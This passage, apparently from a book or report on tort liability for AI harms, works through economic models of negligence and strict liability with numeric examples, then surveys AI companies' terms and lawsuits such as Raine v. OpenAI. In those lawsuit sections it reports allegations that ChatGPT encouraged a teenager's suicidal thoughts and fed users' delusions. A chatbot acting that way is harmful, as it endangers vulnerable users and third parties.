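Brown (1973), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability*, published the first formal economic model of tort law. The Harvard law and economics professor Steven Shavell developed the approach in a 1987 book, and a later survey, Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the standard version. An injurer spends x on care and a victim spends y. The probability of an accident, p(x, y), falls as either of them spends more, and an accident does harm h. The total cost is:

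x + y + p(x, y)h

The best levels of care, x* and y*, minimize this total. At those levels, another dollar of care from either party would prevent at most a dollar of expected harm.

Suppose a company's delivery robots share a street with a cyclist. A better sensor for the robots costs $20 a year, and lights for the bicycle cost $10:

| Precautions | Cost of care | Expected harm to the cyclist | Total cost |
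|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Sensor only | $20 | $60 | $80 |
| Lights only | $10 | $70 | $80 |
| Both | $30 | $35 | $65 |

Both should take care, because that gives the lowest total cost. A court that knows these figures will find the company negligent if it leaves out the sensor. If the cyclist has lights, the company can spend $20 on the sensor or expect to pay $70 in damages, so it buys the sensor. The cyclist expects the company to be careful, so he expects to bear his own losses. Lights cost $10 and reduce those losses from $60 to $35, so he buys them. Neither can do better by changing course alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium.

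If the company had to pay for every accident, even when the cyclist was careless, he would have no financial reason to buy lights, and the total would rise to $80. A defence of contributory negligence restores that reason, because a cyclist without lights would get nothing. Both parties take care again, but the company, rather than the cyclist, bears the remaining $35 of harm. Brown found that both parties take the right amount of care under strict liability with this defence and under all the common versions of negligence, including comparative fault.

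The same logic applies when a developer and a user might together injure a stranger. If the court sets the right standard for each, both will meet it to avoid paying damages, and the stranger will bear any harm that still occurs.

These results assume that courts know how much harm each precaution prevents and can see whether each party took it, and that the parties know the standards and can pay damages. If all this were true, nobody would be negligent, and juries would have no fault to divide. Juries do divide fault, as in *Benavides*, so at least one assumption must fail in practice. For AI, the least realistic assumption may be that courts know how much harm a user's vigilance prevents.

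### When a warning clears the developer

Suppose drivers subscribe to a system that steers and brakes for them. It causes expected harm of $1,000 per driver per year to pedestrians and other strangers. The developer could redesign it for $200 per driver and cut the harm to $300. Alternatively, each driver could take a course and watch the road constantly, which would cost $300 in time and effort. Because people supervise automation poorly, this vigilance would reduce the harm only to 80 percent of its former level, but the court believes it would reduce the harm to 40 percent.

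| Precautions | Cost of care | Actual harm | Actual total | Total the court expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Vigilance only | $300 | $800 | $1,100 | $700 |
| Redesign only | $200 | $300 | $500 | $500 |
| Both | $500 | $240 | $740 | $620 |

The redesign alone is clearly the best choice, even on the court's mistaken figures. But suppose a developer can avoid liability by warning drivers to stay alert. The developer issues the warning and saves $200. The court believes vigilance costs the driver $300 and prevents $600 of harm, so it finds negligent any driver who fails to watch constantly. The driver complies because $300 is less than the $600 or more he would expect to pay in damages.

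The total cost is now $1,100, more than twice the optimum and $100 more than if nobody had taken any precautions. Strangers bear $800 of it, and neither the developer nor the driver owes them anything.

The driver will not pay for the redesign either, because he has already escaped liability by complying with his duty. Guerra, Parisi and Pi, whose model of robot accidents is described below, make the same point about people who operate robots: safety investments "would reduce the risk of accidents, not their expected liability". The redesign would save strangers $560 a year, but a developer that charged an extra $200 for it would find no buyers.

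However, a driver would want the redesigned system if the law relaxed the duty for those who bought it, because he could then avoid $300 of effort by paying $200. A law that requires the same training and vigilance for every system of a given type removes this reason to buy a safer one. Lawmakers who want users to demand safer products could therefore reduce the required training for systems that need less supervision.

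Drivers may also be held liable despite their best efforts. Shavell points out that people can control their general habits of attention but not every lapse, while a court usually sees only the lapse. Suppose the court finds a generally vigilant driver negligent in half of the remaining accidents. His expected damages are $400 without the redesign and $120 with it, so he would pay $200 for it if he could recognise the safer system. A duty that users can fully satisfy, such as completing a course, therefore weakens demand for safety more than one that leaves them partly liable. But holding users liable for lapses they cannot avoid is a harsh way to create that demand.

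### Making the developer act first

The outcome changes if the developer must make every redesign worth its cost before it can rely on users. The court requires the redesign because it prevents $700 of harm for $200, leaving $300 of harm. The court still overrates vigilance and believes it would prevent 60 percent of the remaining harm, or $180, but even that is less than the $300 that constant vigilance costs. Constant vigilance therefore fails the Hand test, the driver has no duty to provide it, and the total returns to $500 despite the court's mistake.

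Only the burdensome extra vigilance becomes unnecessary. A driver would still be negligent for looking at a phone, because keeping it out of one's hands takes almost no effort.

Comment l of the 1998 Restatement, which puts safer design before warnings, is close to this approach. The older comment j is closer to the rule that produced a total of $1,100.

Even a court that doesn't treat the warning as a complete defence can go wrong by assuming that drivers will be vigilant when it asks whether the redesign is worthwhile. It would expect the redesign to reduce harm from $400 to $120. That saving of $280 exceeds the redesign's $200 cost, so the developer would still have to make the change. If a fixed statutory duty also kept drivers watching, the total would be $740, which is wasteful but much better than $1,100.

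If the redesign cost $350, however, the same court would excuse the developer for not making it, even though it would prevent $700 of harm by itself and $560 if every driver stayed vigilant. In this example, a court that assumes too much vigilance wrongly excuses developers for skipping any redesign that costs between $280 and $560, whether or not drivers do what it expects. The danger is greatest for moderately expensive redesigns, because very cheap ones are worth making even on the court's figures.

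Under either approach, the plaintiff must still be able to identify the redesign.

### Users who must pay for all the harm

Suppose instead that drivers are strictly liable, so they pay for all the harm to strangers however careful they were, and the developer pays nothing. A well-informed driver knows that the ordinary system will cost him $1,000 a year in damages and the redesigned one only $300, so he would pay up to $700 more for the redesign. Competing developers offer it for an extra $200, and he buys it. With the redesign, constant watching would cost him $300 and prevent only $60 of harm, so he does not do it. The total cost is $500, made up of $200 for the redesign and $300 in damages.

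*Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) concludes from a formal analysis that manufacturer liability is undesirable when consumers have enough money to pay for the harm they cause. Making users responsible for harm does not by itself weaken a developer's incentive to make AI safer, as long as users pay for the consequences of an unsafe product and can recognise a safer one.

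Both conditions often fail. If drivers cannot tell which system is safer, no developer can charge $200 more for the redesign, so none will make it. If drivers also share the court's faith in vigilance, they will spend $300 on it and the total will be $1,100 again. Underestimating the harm has a similar effect. A driver who thinks the system causes $100 of harm a year, not $1,000, will expect the redesign to save him only $70, so he won't pay $200 for it.

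**Drivers without enough money.** Suppose the $1,000 of expected harm comes from a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 million accident. A driver with $100,000 in assets and no insurance can lose at most $100,000, so his expected liability is $100 a year. The redesign would reduce that by $70, so he will not pay $200 for it. Only a driver with at least about $286,000 to lose would buy the redesign. If an accident did happen, the driver with $100,000 could pay for just a tenth of the victims' losses.

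For consumers with limited assets, Hay and Spier recommend making the manufacturer pay whatever the consumer cannot. The developer would then pay $900,000 after each accident involving the poorer driver, or $900 a year on average. The redesign costs $200 and would reduce this to $270, saving $630, so the developer would adopt it. Hay and Spier found that this rule works best when consumers are alike. If the people who want a product most are also the most dangerous, the rule distorts how much of the product is sold.

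A driver at least knows he is buying a car, but a hospital employee who works with an AI model did not choose it and cannot pay for a redesign, however much liability she faces. Liability can influence the purchase only if the hospital bears some of it.

### Harm that remains after everyone is careful

Even at the optimum, the redesigned system causes $300 of harm a year. Under a negligence rule, strangers bear this harm, so the system's price does not reflect it.

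Suppose a driver values the system at $400 a year and the redesign is its only production cost. He will subscribe at $200, but his use costs society $500, including the harm to strangers, so it would be better if he did without it. If the developer were strictly liable, it would have to charge $500 to cover its costs, and he would not subscribe.

Shavell distinguishes the care people take from their activity level, meaning how much they engage in a risky activity. Courts can ask whether a driver was speeding, but they rarely ask whether his trip was worth the risk. A careful driver who doubles his mileage roughly doubles the danger to strangers and still owes nothing. Under negligence, people therefore tend to do too much of a risky activity. A hospital that meets every safety standard may likewise use its diagnostic model on too many patients.

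Strict liability for the developer corrects the number of subscriptions but not necessarily how much each subscriber drives. Once a driver has paid a flat $500, further miles cost him nothing in liability. If he drives 10,000 miles a year, the developer could instead cover the $300 of harm by charging 3 cents a mile, which would give him a reason to drive less. No rule based only on each party's care can give both injurers and victims the right activity levels, because each would have to bear the whole loss.

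Research creates a similar problem, and it may matter more for AI. The Hand formula applies to precautions that a court can identify. A plaintiff can argue that the developer should have used an eye-tracking camera, but can hardly prove that two more years of research would have produced a safer method nobody has yet invented. If such research could reduce the remaining harm from $300 to $100 per user per year, a developer with a million users could prevent $200 million of harm a year. A developer that has met its duty under negligence would save nothing by doing this research, but would save $200 million a year if it had to pay for the remaining harm.

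### The cheapest cost avoider

In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a simpler rule that places the loss on whoever can avoid the accident at the lowest cost. In the example, the redesign costs about 29 cents for each dollar of harm it prevents, while vigilance actually costs $1.50. Even on the court's mistaken figure of 50 cents for vigilance, the developer can still avoid the harm at lower cost. A court can often make this comparison correctly without knowing the exact effect of either precaution.

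Shavell notes that the idea assumes either party could prevent the accident alone. In that case, only the party that can do so more cheaply should act, and any money the other spends is wasted. Most AI accidents aren't like this. In the street example, the cyclist can prevent some harm more cheaply than the robot company can, but the total cost is lowest when both act. If the company had to pay for everything simply because its precaution is more effective, the cyclist wouldn't fit lights.

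The cheapest avoider may also differ from one error to the next. A developer can correct a model's tendency to miss tumours near the diaphragm much more cheaply than thousands of radiologists can watch for it, but a radiologist can more easily notice that someone has loaded the wrong patient's scan. A law that makes one of them responsible for all errors is likely to place responsibility for many on the wrong party.

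### Price, reputation and contract

Customer demand can give a company a reason to make a safe product even without liability. Shavell distinguishes accidents that hurt customers from accidents that hurt strangers. Customers who might be injured consider that risk when deciding how much to pay for a product. If the $1,000 of harm fell on drivers instead of pedestrians, informed drivers would pay up to $700 for the redesign even if they could never sue. If customers were perfectly informed, companies would make products as safe as they should be without any liability.

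Those customers must know how safe each company's product is, not just the average. If they know only that driving systems cause $1,000 of harm on average, a company that spends $200 on a safer redesign cannot charge more for it. No company then does the redesign, even though customers are right about the risk they face. Liability, including negligence, would restore the incentive. If customers also underestimate the average risk, negligence can still lead companies to make safe products, but people will buy too many of them. Strict liability adds the full cost of the harm to the price, so buyers take it into account.

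Warranties can replace legal liability when buyers understand the danger. A driver who knew about the $1,000 risk could demand a warranty that required the developer to pay for his injuries, which would make the redesign worthwhile for the developer. A driver who thinks the risk is close to zero will see only that the warranty makes the system more expensive. Pedestrians have no contract with the developer and no influence over the system's price.

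Reputation may protect them indirectly, if reports of accidents make drivers reluctant to buy. Misplaced blame could therefore affect safety as well as fairness. If the public attributes crashes to inattentive drivers, as Elish suggests it often does, the developer loses fewer sales and has less reason to improve the system.

Contracts can also shift the cost of user training back to the manufacturer, as Boeing's promise to Southwest would have done. The manufacturer could then build a product that needs less training or, as Boeing did, play down the need for it. The incentive therefore works only if buyers or regulators can check what the product requires of its users.

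### Cars that drive themselves

In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2019 working paper published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 2020, Shavell modelled a future in which all cars are fully autonomous. Every accident involves two cars, and each owner loses $25,000. Manufacturers compete and can record mileage, and buyers know how safe each car is. The owners are identical and care only about average costs, so they do not value insurance for its own sake.

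Suppose an accident causes $50,000 of harm in total, including $25,000 to the car's owner, and a $1,000 safety feature prevents 0.025 accidents on average. Owners should buy the feature, because it prevents an average of $1,250 of harm. With no liability, however, an owner counts only his own losses, expects to save $625, and declines.

Many commentators have recommended making manufacturers strictly liable for the harm their cars cause to others. In Shavell's model, this does not change the owner's incentive to buy the safety feature. After each accident, the owner's manufacturer pays the other owner $25,000 and recovers the money through a mileage fee, while the other car's manufacturer pays for the owner's loss. The owner therefore still bears only $25,000 per accident, now through the fee, and still saves only $625 by buying the feature.

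Shavell proposes making manufacturers pay the damages to the state. The owner then bears his own $25,000 loss and pays a mileage fee that covers the other owner's loss. Because he takes the full $50,000 into account, he buys the feature and drives only when the trip is worth the risk. The drawback is that victims receive no damages and must rely on their own insurance.

He also tested two rules based on fault. If manufacturers must compensate the occupants of other cars when their own cars are not safe enough, they make cars with the right level of safety. But people drive too much, because nobody charges them for the harm that safe cars still cause. If manufacturers must instead compensate their own buyers, the incentive to make cars safer also disappears. Buyers of unsafe cars pay a higher mileage fee but get the same amount back on average as damages, so they have no reason to choose safer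 cars.

Developer liability can still be useful. Shavell's most surprising result depends on every victim also being an owner who suffers a similar loss and pays a similar fee, but pedestrians pay no mileage fee. In the earlier example, a developer under strict liability would redesign the system because it would pay $500 for the redesign and the remaining damages, rather than $1,000 in damages without it. Shavell also assumes that buyers can compare safety levels, and liability matters least when they can. His model is more useful as a warning that damages can cancel out when the same people cause accidents and suffer them than as a case against developer liability.

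### Manufacturer residual liability

Shavell's cars have no human operator who could be careless. *Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) examines robots that still need an operator, who may supervise the robot closely or only maintain it and respond to its alerts. The victim is a separate person, and the manufacturer chooses how much to spend on research. That research makes every use of the robot less likely to cause an accident and reduces the value of human care.

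Under a proposed rule called manufacturer residual liability, an operator whose negligence causes an accident pays for it, and a negligent victim bears the loss. If both were negligent, they bear the loss between them according to local negligence law. If neither was negligent, the manufacturer pays for harm the victim would otherwise bear, even if the robot had no defect.

Guerra and colleagues showed that this leads operators and victims to take the right amount of care if courts set the standards correctly. The manufacturer keeps investing in research until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of harm. It does so even if customers don't recognise or value safety, because a safer robot costs it less in damages, so it can charge a lower price. Courts don't need to know what research was possible. Manufacturers would also have a reason to update old robots, or to lease them so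 that they could replace them later.

Under this rule, careful operators pay nothing for accidents, so they may use the robots too much. The manufacturer can correct this by charging for each mile or operation, as in the example of 3 cents a mile. Guerra and colleagues think it is harder for operators to give manufacturers an incentive to make robots safer. A manufacturer can easily measure how much an operator uses a robot, but an operator can't easily measure how safe the robot is. They therefore prefer to leave the residual loss with the manufacturer. Victims who have no contract with either party may still expose themselves to too much risk, so Guerra and colleagues call the result only second-best.

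In the driving example, the rule works well if the court understands what vigilance demands of users. Such a court would not require them to watch constantly, so the developer would have to pay $1,000 a year under the original system. The developer would choose to spend $200 on the redesign because that would reduce the yearly payment to $300.

If the law overestimates what drivers can do, however, the developer can benefit from their failures. Suppose a statute requires constant vigilance whatever the system's design, and only 30 percent of drivers manage it. In the formal model, the developer pays nothing when the driver was negligent, so it would pay only for accidents involving the vigilant 30 percent, an average of $240 per subscriber. With the redesign it would pay $72 in damages plus $200 for the work, or $272, so leaving the system alone would be cheaper. An unrealistic duty on users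 can thus undo the incentive the rule was meant to create, even though the developer is officially responsible for all remaining accidents.

Guerra and colleagues would limit the problem somewhat by asking whether the operator's negligence was the main cause of the harm. They also see an advantage in manufacturers wanting to prove negligence, because manufacturers would then install recorders that victims could not provide themselves. The records would discourage carelessness. But the manufacturer would control the records, which could make ordinary lapses look like the main cause of an accident.

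No legal system had adopted the rule when they proposed it, and they describe their conclusions as theoretical. Their model leaves out imperfect competition and imperfect information about how careful people were. It also treats the robot's manufacturer as a single company, although many AI systems pass through several companies.

### Developers that sell to other companies

When a company builds a chatbot or a diagnostic tool on someone else's AI model, it can reduce some risks itself and may have to meet safety rules for the finished product. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models the interaction between a company that creates a general-purpose AI system, a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, and a regulator. Weak rules that apply only to specialists can result in less safety than having no rules. In an example with three specialists, this happened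 to two of them. Rules for both the creator and the specialists avoided the problem and made the least safe specialist safer.

A plausible reason is that a creator can leave more of the safety work to a specialist that must do it anyway, much as a developer might rely on a user's duty of vigilance. But the analysis concerns companies rather than end users, and its result applies to weak rules. It doesn't imply that every duty on a hospital makes the underlying AI model worse.

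Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, found no such backfiring in a different model, where one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a customer-service chatbot. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do, which helps every firm, and then bargains with each firm over fees. Each firm can then add safety training that helps only itself before it competes for customers. More training data reduces the cost of accidents, but each addition helps less than the last.

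Competition generally pushed the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take business from rivals. The provider, however, could invest too little, because it paid for the whole improvement but received only part of the benefit through its fees. Minimum safety rules raised investment whether they applied to the provider or to the firms. Strict rules also reduced profits, which could slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market.

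The provider in this model is not liable for accidents, but Tsoy found a similar result in a version where it is, because the provider can pass the liability on through its fees. So moving legal responsibility from one company to another may accomplish little if the companies can adjust their prices.

Tsoy attributes the difference from the earlier model partly to how each represents the cost of safety, and partly to the earlier model's neglect of competition between firms. Neither model settles whether real rules would backfire. Tsoy's model covers only smaller errors that more data can reduce, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, and not catastrophic risks. It also counts accidents as costs to the firms, so harm of any size to a stranger who never complains or sues would not affect anyone's investment.

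### When full developer liability makes users careless

A rule that always makes the developer pay weakens the user's incentive to take care. Suppose the redesigned driving system causes $300 of harm a year, and a driver could halve that by spending $20 worth of time cleaning the sensors and checking that the system is working. The total cost would fall from $500 to $370. But if the developer pays for every accident, the driver saves nothing by making these checks and may well skip them. Making the driver pay for harm caused by skipping them would restore the incentive, and unlike constant vigilance, the checks easily pass the Hand test.

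How serious this is depends on what else the user has to lose. Shavell suggests that people drive carefully mainly because they fear injury or prosecution, so removing their civil liability might change their driving very little. An office worker who approves an AI agent's actions faces no physical danger if it sends a stranger's records to the wrong place. A radiologist is also physically safe, but an error could damage her career, and she presumably cares about her patients. Removing liability is more likely to make users careless when their mistakes harm only other people and nobody will find out who was responsible.

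A developer can discourage some carelessness itself. If it had to pay for every accident, it would have good reason to suspend a driver like McGee after a few lockouts, or to charge him more, and it could do so because the car recorded his behaviour. But the developer of a radiology tool could not tell whether a radiologist had thought about a scan or merely looked at it. Where the developer can't observe an easy and effective precaution, its liability cannot replace a duty on the user.

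## Do AI companies pass risk to users in practice?

Developers don't have to wait for a court to decide how carefully users must check their products. They can write the duty into a contract. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in effect since January 1, people who use ChatGPT must evaluate its output for accuracy before relying on it or sharing it, "using human review as appropriate". They may not use output about a person to make medical, employment, credit or similar decisions about that person. They also accept that they use all output at their "sole risk". (Residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have separate terms.)

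If the output causes harm anyway, OpenAI limits its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240. Users also give up jury trials and class actions, and must take most disputes to individual arbitration unless they opt out within 30 days.

These clauses apply only as far as the law allows. American courts often enforce a waiver of ordinary negligence, such as a gym member's, but usually not a waiver of gross negligence. Product claims are even harder to waive. Under section 18 of the 1998 Restatement, a seller's disclaimer does not defeat a valid claim that a new product injured someone. If courts treat chatbots as products, a physically injured user could therefore bring a design claim despite the "sole risk" clause, at least in states that follow that section.

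Businesses accept similar duties. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement makes the customer solely responsible for its use of the output and for judging whether the output is accurate enough. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) specifically mentioned human review, but the 2025 version does not. Each side's liability is normally capped at 12 months of fees, with exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. The January 2026 version has the same cap, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026), a page from the automated contract tracker ConductAtlas.

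Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms also required users to confirm output independently before relying on it, and Google has warned users since 2023 not to rely on its generative AI for medical, legal or financial advice.

### Specific limits and open-ended duties

Some contractual duties are much easier to follow than others. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, clinicians who use ChatGPT for Healthcare must always verify its information and exercise independent judgment. They also must not use it to analyse medical images, so the hospital in the running example could not use this product to read chest scans. A radiologist can obey that ban without knowing anything about the model's weaknesses. Smart and colleagues prefer specific limits like this to general warnings. The duty to "always verify" is much harder to meet, as the experiments on radiologists showed.

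The same document covers OpenAI's agents, which it calls dots. Users are responsible for what the agents do on their behalf, including purchases. They must set appropriate limits and review the agents' actions and communications.

A user who gives an agent a credit card can reasonably be expected to set a spending limit. But the clause makes no exception for an agent that abandons the user's goal, a failure for which Yao would hold the developer liable. It also applies whether or not the agent asked for approval before acting. Yan's participants let through many excessive actions even when each one required their approval, so the duty to review an agent's work may prevent much less harm than its wording suggests.

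### People who never agreed to the terms

A contract binds only the people who agree to it. The patient in the hospital example never accepted the developer's terms, so a liability cap would not reduce what she could recover from the developer.

In August 2025, a former technology worker named Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. His estate sued OpenAI in federal court, and the executor of his mother's estate sued in a California state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI can try to rely on its terms against Soelberg's estate because he used ChatGPT, but it has no such contract with his mother.

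OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss or pause the first case because of the state proceedings. Judge Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He thought claims about violence against others might end differently from claims about suicide.

Third parties may also need precautions that users won't take. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed her ex-boyfriend's delusions and that he had used it to harass her. *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that a judge ordered the company to keep his account locked until a further hearing in May. If he meant to harm her, training or warning him would not have protected her.

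State governments are also suing OpenAI, and an arbitration clause between the company and its users does not oblige a state attorney general to arbitrate. Florida was the first state to sue, on June 1, 2026, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states announced suits on October 14.

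A contract can shift the cost of a third party's claim through an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses. Under OpenAI's 2025 services agreement, business customers must cover third-party claims related to the customers' applications or content, which includes the model's output.

Suppose the hospital had signed a similar clause and the jury divided the patient's $100,000 in damages as in the earlier example. The patient collects $50,000 from the developer, which then bills the hospital for it. The hospital also owes its own $30,000 share, so it pays $80,000 in total and the developer pays nothing. The patient is no worse off, but the developer no longer saves money by preventing such errors, unless the hospital can negotiate a lower price or buy a safer model.

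Many courts interpret these clauses narrowly when a company tries to recover the cost of its own negligence, so the hospital might be able to resist paying. OpenAI indemnifies customers only against intellectual property claims, while customers must indemnify OpenAI against any kind of claim about their content. The 12-month cap does not apply to either party's indemnity. A clinic that pays $6,000 a year could therefore owe far more than that under its indemnity, although it could normally recover no more than $6,000 from OpenAI for a bad output. OpenAI's consumer terms require an indemnity only from businesses and organisations.

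### The user's breach as a defence

OpenAI has also used its terms to defend itself against a user's family. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege in *Raine v. OpenAI* that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and discouraged him from confiding in them. Their *Complaint* (2025) includes claims for defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence.

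In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing his death and blamed any harm at least partly on his misuse of ChatGPT. It said he had broken its terms by using ChatGPT without parental permission, seeking information about self-harm and getting around its safeguards. It also cited the clause against relying on output as a sole source of truth, and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

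Breaking the terms does not automatically defeat an injury claim. In California, a victim's misuse usually reduces the damages, and it excuses the manufacturer completely only when it was too extraordinary to foresee. OpenAI could easily foresee that some teenagers would use ChatGPT without asking their parents, especially since a company that forbids a use has plainly thought about it. The terms are also a weak defense because minors can generally cancel their contracts. The parents also have their own wrongful death claim, though a jury could reduce it for their son's share of the fault.

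The argument about safeguards is stronger, since a company can't make a chatbot impossible to manipulate. Its strength depends on how much effort the user needed to get around them. A jury might assign him more of the fault if he needed an elaborate technique. But if a simple change of wording was enough, the episode looks more like evidence of a weak safeguard, just as McGee's quick way of ending Autopilot lockouts was evidence against Tesla.

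No ruling has settled these questions. In February 2026 the court in San Francisco coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026). The court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists *Raine* among them. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that there were about two dozen suits by July and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. The judge was still working out how to handle them, and the litigation could last for years.

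### The Florida State University shooting

OpenAI has made a different argument in a woman's lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company has asked a federal court to dismiss the case. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

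Under American law, people usually have no duty to protect someone from another person's crime unless they have a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. California's highest court applied this exception in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), holding that a therapist may have to take steps to protect a person whom a patient threatens. OpenAI can argue that its relationship with its users is much less close than a therapist's relationship with a patient.

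But the plaintiff is complaining about ChatGPT's answers as well as OpenAI's silence. If those answers made the shooting more likely, she can argue that OpenAI helped create the danger and so owed ordinary care to the people it put at risk. The court would then have to decide how much OpenAI could foresee. Asking when a building is busy would reveal little by itself, but it would reveal a great deal if the user had already said they wanted to kill people. Software could flag that combination without an employee reading every conversation.

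A duty on users would add almost nothing in such a case, because the law already forbids murder and training would not make a murderer use a chatbot responsibly. If OpenAI wins, it will probably be because the court thinks the company could not reasonably have prevented the attack.

### Should people check what an AI tells them?

OpenAI's warnings about errors helped it win *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that a Georgia state court decided in May 2025. Fred Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and ChatGPT falsely described a radio host, Mark Walters, as a defendant accused of embezzlement. Riehl had received repeated warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong. He soon established that the accusation was false, and he did not publish it.

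Judge Tracie Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, partly because of the warnings. She found no proof of negligence either, since OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and had warned users that some remained. Walters also lost because he had suffered no actual loss and because he did not show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, as a public figure must.

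Walters was a third party who never agreed to OpenAI's terms, yet warnings to someone else weakened his claim. This can happen in defamation because the harm depends on readers believing the statement. A warning to a radiologist would not protect her patient in the same way, because a tumour she misses keeps growing whether or not she was warned.

A German court took a much stricter view of a similar argument in LG München I (2026), decided on May 28. When people typed a Munich publisher's name into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". Google's AI Overview, the summary above the ordinary search results, then said the publisher was known for dubious practices and described subscription traps. It had confused the publisher and a related company with unconnected businesses. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026)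 notes that the first source the overview cited, a law firm's article, mentioned neither company.

The publishers complained on February 2. Google replied that it could not process the emailed complaint and sent them to an online form, which they filled in. A similar summary still appeared eight days later.

Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court held that even if users could check the overview and knew that they should, this did not excuse a false statement. German press law already protects people from false headlines, even if a reader could learn the truth from the article. Like a headline, the overview was complete in itself, and it contained no warning that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

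Many AI products are sold as a way to save time, and the companies selling them can't realistically assume that users will spend the saved time checking the output. Google was also better placed to check its summary, because it could have compared it with the cited pages once, while each reader would have had to repeat the work.

The decision is a limited guide to negligence. The court issued a temporary injunction rather than awarding damages, and the German rule it applied does not require fault. It did not decide whether Google had to check a summary before anyone complained, because these publishers had already complained. It also rejected part of their request. Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reported on June 12 that Google would appeal. In a statement quoted by The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own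 words* (2026), the company repeated that people can "dig deeper and verify".

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on this kind of liability. A Frankfurt court accepted it in principle in 2025 but dismissed the claim because the disputed summary was not false. In May 2026, a higher court in Hamm reached a similar result under unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which could settle the issue nationwide.

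The Georgia and Munich rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the users were in different positions. Riehl was an editor who was shown the warnings and discovered the error himself. Anyone who searched for the publisher could see the Munich summary, and readers saw no warning. A duty to check made sense for Riehl, but much less for a customer who wanted a quick answer about a bookshop.

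In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Schneier (2026) supports the Munich approach because of its effect on incentives. If businesses were liable for an employee's mistakes but not for an AI's, they would have a reason to replace careful employees with error-prone software. He cites tests in which about 10 percent of AI Overviews contained mistakes, and estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second. His estimate is too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary, but even a much lower number would be far more than injured people could find and report one by one.

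### Risks that companies accept

Developers have accepted some risks that they could have left with customers. Google and OpenAI promised in late 2023 to defend business customers against certain copyright claims, and Anthropic followed in January 2024. OpenAI's current service terms cover claims that a business customer's use of ChatGPT's output infringes someone's intellectual property, and its 2025 services agreement exempts this protection from the liability cap.

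Customers lose the copyright indemnity if they knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe, ignored or switched off the filters, or altered the output. This resembles manufacturer residual liability, because the developer pays for the remaining harm only if the customer has been careful. A similar indemnity for medical errors would cover a hospital that had tested the model and followed the instructions. OpenAI offers no such indemnity for medical errors, and its consumer terms contain no copyright indemnity.

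The Raines also alleged in their complaint that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If that is true, the company took more care over copyright, which regularly brought it lawsuits from large publishers, than over self-harm. But stopping a conversation with a suicidal person may itself do harm, so blocking these conversations is less simple than blocking requests for copyrighted material.

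Lawsuits seem to have prompted safeguards. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of protections it wanted to improve, including how it blocks harmful content and how users reach emergency services. It introduced parental controls the following month. Character.AI, the defendant in *Garcia*, stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. Regulators and the press were also pressing both companies, so it isn't clear from the timing how much the lawsuits contributed. But the timing does suggest that the companies still had some reason to make their products safer, despite their disclaimers.

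Volvo's chief executive promised in 2015 that the company would accept full liability when its cars drove themselves. Mercedes-Benz made a similar commitment for Drive Pilot, an automated driving system it began selling in Germany in 2022. Drivers using the system could look away from the road but had to take over when alerted.

Mercedes initially limited Drive Pilot to suitable motorways and to 60 kilometres per hour, and the software enforced those limits. Tesla had stated the equivalent limit on Autopilot in its manual but had not enforced it through software. A company that expects to pay for a crash has a strong reason to build the restriction into the car, though customers may then seldom be able to use the system.

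### What insurers will cover

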